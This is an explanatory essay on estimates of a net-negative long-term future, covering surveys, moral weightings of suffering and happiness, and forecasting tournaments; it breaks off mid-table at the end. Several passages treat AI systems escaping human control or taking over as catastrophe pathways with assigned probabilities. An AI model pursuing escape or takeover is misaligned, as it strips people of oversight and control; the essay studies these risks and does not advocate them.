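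The medians are similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

These medians can't serve as the pathway probabilities in the formula because the six of them add up to between 70% and 82.5%, not 100%. The medians for the three scenarios in which AI escapes human control total at most 37.5%, but when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for those three, the median total was 50%. The average answers work better, at 15–18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for the rest. They add up to at least 100%, and might exceed it because the organisers asked people to skip any scenario they had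 thought about for less than an hour.

All these figures are conditional on an AI catastrophe. Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability of such a catastrophe at any point in the future, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Multiplying the median for catastrophe by the median for misuse gives about 1%, and multiplying the means gives about 4%. The results for war are about the same. These products are rough because the respondents who thought misuse most likely may not be the ones who thought catastrophe most likely.

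The survey's figures are also probabilities of catastrophe rather than of a future not worth living. The survey separates catastrophes by cause but not by outcome, so "misuse" covers both a group that kills everyone and a group that runs a permanent torture state. It has no question about futures without an AI catastrophe, which have a 90% chance on the median answer. If 1% of those futures were net-negative, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the total. If 30% were, they would add 27 points, while all the AI catastrophes together could add at most 10.

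### A future worth drastically less than it could have been

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked them how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons.

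| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | About 40% |

The two rows describe many of the same futures, so adding them would count those futures twice. Bensinger asked both questions in case the answers turned out to be very different, and some were. One person gave 15% and 50%, and several said that even good research is useless if the people who build the AI ignore it. Another respondent gave the first question the higher number, reasoning that a massive research effort might also prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

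The second question comes closest to the takeover pathway. It leaves out a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly, since that AI does what the person deploying it wanted, but it covers AI systems that go wrong without taking over.

The main difficulty for the formula is the phrase "drastically less". One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, pointed out that it could describe a future that is great but could have been much greater, or one with "very negative utility". This respondent tried to compromise between the two meanings, and would have given a lower number for the second alone. Most other respondents didn't say how they divided their answers, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the 30% median belongs to net-negative futures.

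There was no agreed threshold for "drastically" either. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said losing 10% of reachable galaxies would be a clear existential catastrophe. Others thought the term implied losing most of the future's value, perhaps 90%. By Bensinger's standard, a future could be worth 90% of the best possible one and still count as a catastrophe.

Bensinger's results look much gloomier than those from the 2020 survey. His median was 30% for a catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what people wanted, while the earlier survey's was 10% for every kind of AI catastrophe, including misuse, even though the broader category should have the higher number. The difference may be partly due to who replied. MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. In the earlier survey, only 1 of 43 worked there.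 But Bensinger's median is still 26% without MIRI's staff and everyone who gave no affiliation. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write in any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem more normal.

### From extremely good to extremely bad

A much larger group has answered a question that at least covers both good and bad outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024 and wrote in *FAQ* (2025) that the results were "coming soon".

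Respondents had to assume that AI will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table includes a 2019 survey by another team that used the same scale.

| Overall impact on humanity | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
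| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2% | 5% | 9% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the survey's first edition, in which the median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. By 2022, the median for extremely good had fallen to 10%, while the median for extremely bad was still 5%. The mean for extremely bad fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the 2023 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence thirteen years sooner than the 2022 respondents had.

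The 2023 means add up to 100%, so they can be read as the average respondent's distribution. The bottom two steps total 27%, but that figure doesn't measure the chance of a net-negative future.

The scale measures the impact of AI, so "on balance bad" presumably means worse than without AI. That would include a future that is pleasant but would otherwise have been wonderful. The question also covers only humanity, so a respondent could correctly answer "extremely good" about a future that is net-negative once animals or digital minds are counted.

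The lowest step's only example is extinction, but respondents who expected a far worse future, such as permanent agony, would have had to put it there too, because the scale goes no lower. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), think respondents mostly had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind, because the answers were close to those for a separate question about these outcomes. If so, little of the 9% reflects futures worse than extinction.

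The medians for the two questions are indeed close, but the means are not. Each respondent also got one of three versions of the extinction question:

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

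These means are well above the 9% for "extremely bad", even though only the 9% is conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving. Some respondents may think, like one person in the 2026 summit survey, that permanent disempowerment need not be extremely bad. Others may have given smaller numbers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

A second oddity in the table affects any total built from separate pathways. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second row should be no higher than the first, but both its median and its mean are higher. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different people to each version of the question, so the wording is the most likely cause. When a question names a specific way for things to go wrong, people may find it easier to imagine and give it a higher probability. If they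 do the same when asked separately about takeover, misuse and war, the sum will be higher than their answer to one question about all three, even if the pathways don't overlap.

### Ord's two totals

Ord avoids part of this problem by giving totals as well as separate risks. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 6, and the chance that humanity "avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential" at about 1 in 2. By fulfilling its potential, he means achieving something close to the best future open to us. Aird's database records both figures, with Ord's warning that such estimates are only meant to show the right order of magnitude.

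The second figure, a 50% chance that humanity succeeds, is more useful here because it covers all of the future. Catastrophes by 2120 account for about 17 percentage points of the remaining 50%. The other 33 points must come from later catastrophes, or from futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe but never comes close to what it could have achieved.

Ord doesn't say how much of either part is net-negative. The 17 points include extinction, and the 33 points might include a long and fairly happy civilisation that never achieves much. If the best future open to us is a good one, the successful half can't be net-negative, so his totals imply an upper limit of about 50% but no lower limit above zero. The total would be 5% if a tenth of the unsuccessful futures were net-negative, and 25% if half were.

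Dickens, who gave one number for bad and barely good futures together, put the chance that civilisation achieves its potential at 1 in 50, a twenty-fifth of Ord's figure. Someone who accepted this estimate could still believe that the remaining 98% is nearly all futures that are either empty or quite pleasant, and so give a net-negative future a lower probability than someone who agreed with Ord.

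## Why do the estimates differ so much?

Forecasters can disagree about the chance of a net-negative future because they expect different things to happen, or because they would judge the same events differently. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) separates these two reasons in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*. Whether the future has positive expected value depends on how much suffering and happiness it will contain, and on how much weight a person gives to suffering compared with happiness.

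David Althaus names the two quantities in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. A person's N-ratio (N for "normative") is their exchange rate, the number of units of good needed to make up for one unit of bad. Their E-ratio is the number of units of good they expect for each unit of bad. The future's expected value is positive if the E-ratio is larger than the N-ratio. Someone who expects 50 units of good for each unit of bad is an optimist if their N-ratio is 10 and a pessimist if it is 100.

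### One future, judged by different values

Imagine a future with 990 billion people who have good lives and 10 billion digital workers in extreme suffering. If happiness and suffering of the same intensity count equally, each person's life is worth +10 and each worker's life is worth −100. The good adds up to 9.9 trillion units and the bad to 1 trillion.

| Moral view | Good (trillions) | Bad (trillions) | Total (trillions) |
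|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian: equal weight | 9.9 | 1 | +8.9 |
| Suffering counts 5 times as much | 9.9 | 5 | +4.9 |
| Suffering counts 20 times as much | 9.9 | 20 | −10.1 |
| Nothing can make up for extreme suffering | Irrelevant | 1 | Negative |
| Creating happy lives adds no value | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Only humans count | 9.9 | 0 | +9.9 |

The facts are the same in every row. The total becomes negative once suffering counts more than 9.9 times as much as happiness. Using average welfare instead of the total would not change the sign, because dividing by the number of beings can't make a positive total negative.

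The classical utilitarian row matches Stafforini's position. He gives no extra weight to the most extreme suffering, so a pain twice as strong counts twice as much. In a 2015 table of values, he put 1% on negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering, while Tomasik put 90%. The philosopher Simon Knutsson believes that positive welfare can never make up for a life going badly, that there is really no such thing as positive welfare, and that the best possible population size is zero. On this view, any future in which anyone suffers is net-negative, so the probability of a net-negative future is almost the same as the probability that sentient life continues.

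DiGiovanni defended suffering-focused views, which give extra weight to preventing suffering, in a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He uses a puzzle that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In the puzzle, one world contains only extremely happy people who never suffer. A second world contains an even larger number of people in torment, plus a gigantic number whose lives are barely worth living. If slight happiness adds up without limit, the second world is better once the barely happy group is large enough, which DiGiovanni finds very hard to accept.

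The alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme agony has to prefer a mediocre world to a near-utopia with a tiny chance of one such agony. DiGiovanni grants that this is counterintuitive, but points out that classical utilitarians also get strange results when they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values. Arrhenius showed that five principles about populations, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true, so everyone has to give up at least one.

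Ordinary people seem to lean towards the suffering-focused side. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people, who on average gave suffering more weight than happiness. But for the trillion beings above, it matters whether suffering gets 2 times or 20 times the weight of happiness.

Althaus suggests measuring how people weigh suffering against happiness by asking how many people a utopia would need before they would create it together with 100 people in extreme suffering. An answer of 1,000 means ten happy people make up for one who suffers. Some people might say a billion, or that no number is enough. Althaus warns that the answers depend on the wording and the type of suffering. For example, a person might want many years of happiness in return for a minute of torture, but only an hour of happiness for a week of depression.

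Ursula K. Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas presents a more extreme version of this choice. Everyone in Omelas is joyful except one child, who must suffer alone in a dark room. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik argues that people who think Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider their support for space colonisation, because almost any future we can realistically expect would be worse than Omelas. That prediction is a factual claim, so someone could reject Omelas and still believe that a real civilisation would eventually end such suffering.

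The row in which happy lives add no value follows what Gottlieb calls a strict person-affecting view. On this view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist miss out on nothing. The table combines this view with the widespread belief that creating miserable lives is bad. Gottlieb finds it more plausible that new happy lives have some value. If they had a tenth of their full value, the total would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 trillion, or almost zero.

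Whether animals and digital minds count is partly a factual question, since many people think only conscious beings have welfare. But people who agree about which beings are conscious must still decide how much each one matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* with a model in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space, along with its animals. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. A human has about 85 billion neurons, so an animal with a million counts for about 1/85,000 of a human by neuron count but about 1/290 by the square root. They had little confidence in several other assumptions, such as those about insect welfare, and changing these could reverse the result again.

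### How much of the gap do values explain?

Suppose two forecasters have different expectations about the ratio of good to bad in the future. All the numbers are invented.

| Good for each unit of bad | Cheerful forecaster | Gloomy forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 to 100 | 40% | 15% |
| More than 100 | 20% | 5% |

Their probabilities of a net-negative future then depend on how much good they think it takes to make up for one unit of bad.

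| Good needed for one unit of bad | Cheerful forecaster | Gloomy forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 95% |

The lowest estimate is 10% and the highest is 95%. The share of this 85-point gap that values explain depends on whether the values or the facts change first. Changing only the cheerful forecaster's values can raise the estimate from 10% to 80%, which attributes 70 points to values and leaves 15 for the facts. If the facts change first, they account for 40 points and values for 45.

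The published estimates differ mainly because the researchers disagree about what will happen. Tomasik's estimate of just under 50% and Stafforini's of 10% both weigh happiness and suffering roughly as a classical utilitarian would, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about the future. Values mainly explain why Tomasik's better-known estimate of 72% leaves out happiness. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he notes that negative utilitarians consider an action good if it prevents net suffering, whatever it does to happiness.

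Some disagreement about values may remain even in the figures that use the same weights. Stafforini thinks there is a natural way to match the intensity of a pleasure with that of a pain, and Tomasik doesn't, so "equal weight" may not mean quite the same thing to both of them.

Anthis's view is another sign that beliefs about the facts matter a lot. He gives equal weight to a unit of good and a unit of bad, and counts new lives the same way as existing ones. These values are close to Stafforini's, but Anthis does not think the expected value of humanity's expansion into space is highly positive.

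### Do people want a good future?

Stafforini originally estimated 1% because he expected the agents who shape the future to strongly prefer happiness to suffering, and to have driven most other sentient species extinct.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a longer version of this argument. They expect future agents to have very powerful tools, so a lot depends on what those agents want for others. Their wishes could be parallel to ours (what we would want after careful reflection), orthogonal (concerned with things we consider neutral), or anti-parallel (valuing exactly what we think is bad). An AI that only wants paperclips, for example, has orthogonal wishes and no particular dislike of happy people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think anti-parallel wishes will be rare, because very few of the things an agent could want are the exact opposite of what we want.

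Human behaviour gives this some support. Most people would rather others were happy, if it required no sacrifice, and few wish suffering on people in general. Societies ban hurting people much more often than they ban helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to torment some powerless group and 95% objected, the majority could make it illegal.

Anthis replies that people also want power, status, novelty and revenge. An advanced civilisation might create suffering for war games, safaris, scientific experiments or threats against its rivals. He also mentions that people committed many historical atrocities with supposedly good intentions.

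DiGiovanni makes a different objection, that kindness can increase suffering too. Groups that want to spread life will tend to outnumber those that don't, and spreading life also spreads whatever misery comes with it. Future people could therefore share most of our values and still create a future that DiGiovanni would consider bad.

The disagreement is clearest in a calculation that Brauner and Grosse-Holz made for people who care only about reducing suffering. They guessed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would endorse as on the opposite aims, so about 2.5% would go towards creating suffering. They also assumed a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings in need of help, and that a quarter of the altruistic resources would then go to reducing their suffering. The expected share spent on reducing suffering is therefore about 5%, twice the share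 spent on creating it.

DiGiovanni accepted the whole calculation except the 40, which he thought should be at most 10. With that change, about 10% of the resources create suffering and 4.5% relieve it. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses, and DiGiovanni has no data for his 10 either, so the calculation mostly shows that changing one guess can reverse the answer.

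### Suffering that nobody intended

A civilisation could cause suffering as a side effect even if almost nobody wants others to suffer. Tomasik expects an advanced civilisation to capture much more of the stars' energy than plants and animals do, and to use it for computing. Some of the programs might learn from something like pain, and their owners might keep using them because they work well. Human scientists might also run simulations of suffering animals, as he thinks an AI might after a takeover. He thinks more computation would mean more suffering unless suffering was extremely rare in it.

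He applies the same reasoning to the hope that humans would rescue suffering animals on other planets. Even if every habitable planet had such animals and humans helped them all, he would still expect colonisation to increase suffering, because life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy available for computing. This is a good reason to expect more total suffering, but a weaker one to expect more suffering than happiness, since the same computers could also run happy minds.

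Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that powerless minds could greatly outnumber the agents in charge, but do not think these minds would have to be miserable. Animals may feel pain more intensely than pleasure because one injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can help it nearly as much. Animals also get bored or full, which stops them from endlessly enjoying one thing and neglecting everything else. Designers of digital minds could leave out both features. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think designers could avoid most suffering without losing much productivity, so even a little concern for such minds would be enough to prevent most of it.

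They add that some agents might create minds just to make them happy. A digital worker would be good at its job, and any happiness would be incidental, but a mind designed for happiness could get far more of it from the same energy. A few altruists could therefore outweigh a lot of accidental suffering, and a few sadists could outweigh a lot of accidental happiness, which is why the ratio of 40 to 1 matters so much.

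DiGiovanni replies that good may be harder to produce than bad. Many longtermists believe that a really good life needs a combination of things, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. If agents devote 40 times as many resources to producing good as to producing bad, but each unit of good takes 50 times as many resources to produce, the future will contain 1.25 units of bad for every unit of good.

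This objection doesn't apply to Stafforini's view, because he thinks that only experiences have value and that happiness is therefore all a good life needs. Different values lead to different forecasts here because the two sides disagree about what someone would have to build to make the future good.

### Will good values last?

The optimists' argument also requires that kind people, or their successors, keep control for a very long time. Competition might favour agents who care only about their own power, but Paul Christiano argues that it will favour patience. An altruist who cares about the distant future has as much reason as anyone to survive and gather resources now, and can do good with them later. DiGiovanni points out that a superintelligent sadist or a paperclip maximiser could be just as patient. Tomasik accepts Christiano's logic but notes that humane values have only modest control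 over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

Values may also drift if people can modify their own minds. One critic of the optimists imagines a society that makes itself less anxious and becomes slightly more impulsive as a side effect. Its members, now more impulsive, choose the next change, and the process repeats for thousands of years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such drift to lead to values unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them, but they admit that agents who don't care about others can still do enormous harm.

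If there are moral truths, future people might discover them and act on them. Tomasik gives a 98% probability to moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no objective moral facts, while Stafforini gave it 30% in November 2020. Tomasik adds that intelligent beings might not care about a moral truth even if they found one. He mentions the many brilliant people who know that eating meat causes suffering and eat it anyway.

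### Anthis's lists

Anthis collected six arguments for a positive expected value, six for a negative one and eleven that could go either way. He wanted people to consider all of them, because he thought effective altruists had either ignored the question or picked out only a few. Ten of the twelve positive and negative arguments form natural pairs.

| Subject | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
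|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have done terrible harm to each other and to animals |
| Intentions | People tend to want good more than bad | People want things that harm others, such as power |
| Evolution | It can favour altruism | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Beings that can suffer may be powerless |
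| Dealings with others | Cooperation benefits everyone involved | Threats can cause suffering |

The same evidence can support both arguments in a pair. Factory farming is a sign that humans do great harm, but also that they mostly do it without wanting animals to suffer. Anthis tries to avoid double-counting such evidence by dividing it among the arguments it supports.

He also scored each argument and combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different ways of adding up the arguments gave each result, so they don't imply a 70% chance of a net-negative future. Anthis says to treat all such estimates with great skepticism.

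### Good on average, or probably good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less optimistic than Stafforini about the probability of a good future, and say in a footnote that they don't necessarily think most futures will be good. They think the good futures will be much further above zero than the bad ones are below it, because few agents will try to make things as bad as possible.

Another footnote has an example with made-up values for space colonisation:

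| Moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that indifferent and good agents are equally likely to be in control. For someone with balanced values, the future then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 100 = +47.5, but still a 50% chance of being net-negative. For someone who focuses on preventing bad, the expected value is −55 and the chance of a net-negative future is 100%.

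Their argument therefore does not support a figure as low as Stafforini's 1% or 10%. Someone could accept all of it and still agree with Tomasik that suffering has a nearly 50% chance of outweighing happiness. Tomasik himself suggested in 2020 that a few unlikely but extreme futures might dominate the expected value, and that very good ones were plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

### If humans stay in charge

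The future could also go badly without an AI takeover, tyranny or great war, if people keep treating other beings as they do now.

Farm animals are the clearest precedent. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, there are three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. People built these farms to get cheap meat, though many of them say they care about how animals are treated.

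Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink a lot or end, as moral concern widens and plant-based or lab-grown meat becomes cheaper, though they acknowledge that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. DiGiovanni agrees that factory farming may well end, but doubts that it will be the only case of its kind. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of suffering would have been badly wrong, since industrial farming was about to grow enormously.

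Stafforini and Tomasik have similar expectations about how attitudes toward animals will change this century. In 2015, Tomasik gave a 60% chance that by 2100, if biological humans still exist, most people will see factory farming as a great evil of the past. Stafforini gave 70% in November 2020. Both gave a 15% chance that wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by then, on the same condition. Their disagreement about the far future therefore doesn't seem to come from different expectations for animals in this century.

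Wild animals are harder to help than farm animals because people would have to deliberately reduce disease and starvation in the wild, whereas shoppers can switch to lab-grown meat without thinking about ethics. Many environmentalists would also oppose intervening in the wild. Most small animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most views that focus on welfare would judge wild animals' lives to be bad overall.

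Humans have so far reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats, which could be good if those animals' lives are mostly bad. Space colonisation could reverse that. DiGiovanni supposes a 0.0001% chance that humans fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or simulate that much wildlife. That chance adds as much expected wildlife as one extra Earth, but it adds almost nothing to the probability of a net-negative future, which depends on how likely people are to do this at all. Tomasik notes that making another planet habitable would probably take thousands of years and that human-level digital minds should arrive well before then, so simulated animals may matter more than real ones.

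Digital workers could be the largest group. If there were 1,000 for every human, and each human life was worth +10, the total would be negative once the average worker's life fell below −0.01. People might not notice lives that were only slightly bad, particularly those of minds very different from their own. DiGiovanni expects people to find it even harder to sympathise with such minds than with animals. Cooperation might not protect the workers either. As Anthis explains, minds that others have always controlled may have nothing to offer in return. But if the work doesn't require the ability to suffer, their makers might be able to build workers without it.

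In his 2020 comment, Tomasik wrote that a human-led future could turn out well or badly. If power is spread fairly evenly, people can look after themselves, and even selfishness may produce much more happiness than suffering. If a few people control a great many powerless beings, there may be nobody to look after those beings. He noted that oppressive political systems were very common in the past and are still widespread.

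People might notice their mistake and stop. Moral concern has widened before, for example when countries abolished slavery, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz found little hard evidence for a general trend. Anthis adds that past progress has helped only a narrow range of the beings who may exist in future. Progress could also stall if today's values become locked in. The civilisations most willing to stop would also be the least likely to go badly in the first place. Indifferent rulers would have no reason to stop, even if they knew about the suffering.

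### Why the highest estimates depend on human control

If takeover, misuse, war and extinction have a combined chance of 40%, they can add at most 40 percentage points to the chance of a net-negative future. Anyone who puts the total at 70% needs another 30 points from the remaining 60%, so they must think that humans who avoid all these catastrophes still have at least an even chance of creating a net-negative future. In practice that chance would have to be higher than even, because extinction usually leaves nobody to suffer and not all of the 40 points would count.

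The published figures for human-inspired colonisation depend even more on what happens if humans stay in control, because the chance of an AI takeover barely affects them. Tomasik's reasons for pessimism, such as simulated animals and programs that suffer, apply to a civilisation that humans still control.

Suffering-focused values give this branch even more weight. If only one life in a million was full of agony, a population of a trillion would still include a million such lives. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for extreme suffering would call that future net-negative, however happy everyone else was. If they also shared Stafforini's view that an uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering, they would put the probability of a net-negative future near 100% if humans stay in charge, but low if AI takes over.

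## How far can these numbers be trusted?

Nobody will ever be able to check Tomasik's, Stafforini's or Dickens's estimates against the facts, because the future happens only once and one outcome can't show whether 10% or 40% was the better estimate. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can count how often it rained on the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain. Past events don't supply the probabilities either. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe global catastrophes have never happened.

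We can therefore judge these numbers only indirectly, by how well the same methods work on questions whose answers we later learn, and by whether careful people who use them agree.

### How people arrive at a number

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various existential hazards are. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

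They also rated the methods informally. In the table, "rigour" mainly means how well a method uses the little evidence there is. The examples come from estimates in earlier sections.

| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Tomasik's 72% | Low to medium | Very low |
| Multiplying a chain of steps | 80,000 Hours' 0.3% for permanent tyranny | Low | Low |
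| Simple survey | AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers | Medium | Low |
| Giving more weight to people with good forecasting records | None | Low to medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | None | Medium to high | Medium |

A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but Beard and colleagues found that few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having done any. Overconfidence is common, and it is a bigger problem when people's names are attached to a figure.

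Breaking a question into steps makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the answer can still be wildly wrong. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on dangerous influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

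Surveys work better when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Some people are much better forecasters than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters", who predicted world events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts. But their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead, and a net-negative future could be thousands of years away.

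Beard and colleagues would like more structured discussion. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. By 2020, nobody had used it to quantify existential risk.

### Why forecasters avoid the question

A forecasting contest needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether an event has happened. "Will there be a nuclear explosion in a city by 2030?" is easy to resolve, but to resolve "Will the bad in all lives outweigh the good?", a judge would have to know which beings can feel, how good or bad their lives are and where the zero point lies.

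The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran into this problem in its 2023 project on AI risk. Josh Rosenberg explained in a reply to Ryan Greenblatt (in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*) that the organisers had wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. They consulted experts but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and had even more trouble defining the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

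Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the narrower definition they settled on. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which means that one of these begins before 2100 and lasts for at least a million years:

- the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- the human population stays below 1 million

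This definition leaves out most of the net-negative futures that people worry about. A permanent world dictatorship with 10 billion miserable subjects wouldn't count, because it would have far too many people and probably too large an economy. A rich civilisation that ran on suffering digital workers wouldn't count either. Greenblatt told the organisers that their definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because he expected some people to survive and the economy to grow enormously.

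The project did ask about wellbeing, in an extra survey that one of the participants suggested. Forecasters estimated the chance that human misuse of AI would push average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10 by 2100. The median was 2% among participants who were worried about AI and 4% among the skeptics. The skeptics were slightly more pessimistic, but the two groups were strikingly close given their enormous disagreement about extinction.

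Even these answers aren't probabilities of a net-negative future, because they cover only humans and only this century, and a life that scores below 4 could still be worth living. The survey also asked how likely AI is to cause at least one of extinction, the loss of half the population, or wellbeing below 4 within the next thousand years. The median answer was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the worried group. These totals combine extinction with futures in which people survive but are unhappy.

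Some experts also worry about their reputations. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many at first disputed that it could happen. He got useful answers by asking what properties such a disease would need, but the specialists still didn't want him to quote them.

### What happens when people spend months on it?

Extinction is easier to define than a future not worth living, and the Forecasting Research Institute has studied it in more depth. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

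The individual answers were much further apart. A reader of the results later calculated that, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, 5% of participants gave less than about one in a million and 5% gave more than 37%. Even without those extremes, the highest answer was almost 400,000 times the lowest.

Some estimates were careless. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone else apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

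The 2023 project partly tested whether more effort would help. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
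|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

These are estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, under the narrow definition. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

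Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces part of it to more general outlooks. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The participants looked for events before 2030 that might bring them closer together, but one of the best they found was expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

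By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

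The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people who did well on these questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term than people who did badly. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than they would have by predicting that nothing would change. That method can't be used to predict whether the future will be net-negative, because people disagree about whether the world already is.

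### A disagreement traced to its inputs

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. James Fodor estimated 0.05% in a critique of the book, so Ord's figure is 200 times as high.

Ord doesn't show a calculation for his figure. Fodor multiplied four probabilities, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with his own numbers for the same steps. Shah then repeated the calculation for a world with many AI systems that could seize power together.

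| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Fodor | Shah, a single AI | Shah, many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at essentially everything within a century | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It is able to take over | 10% | 5% | About 95% |
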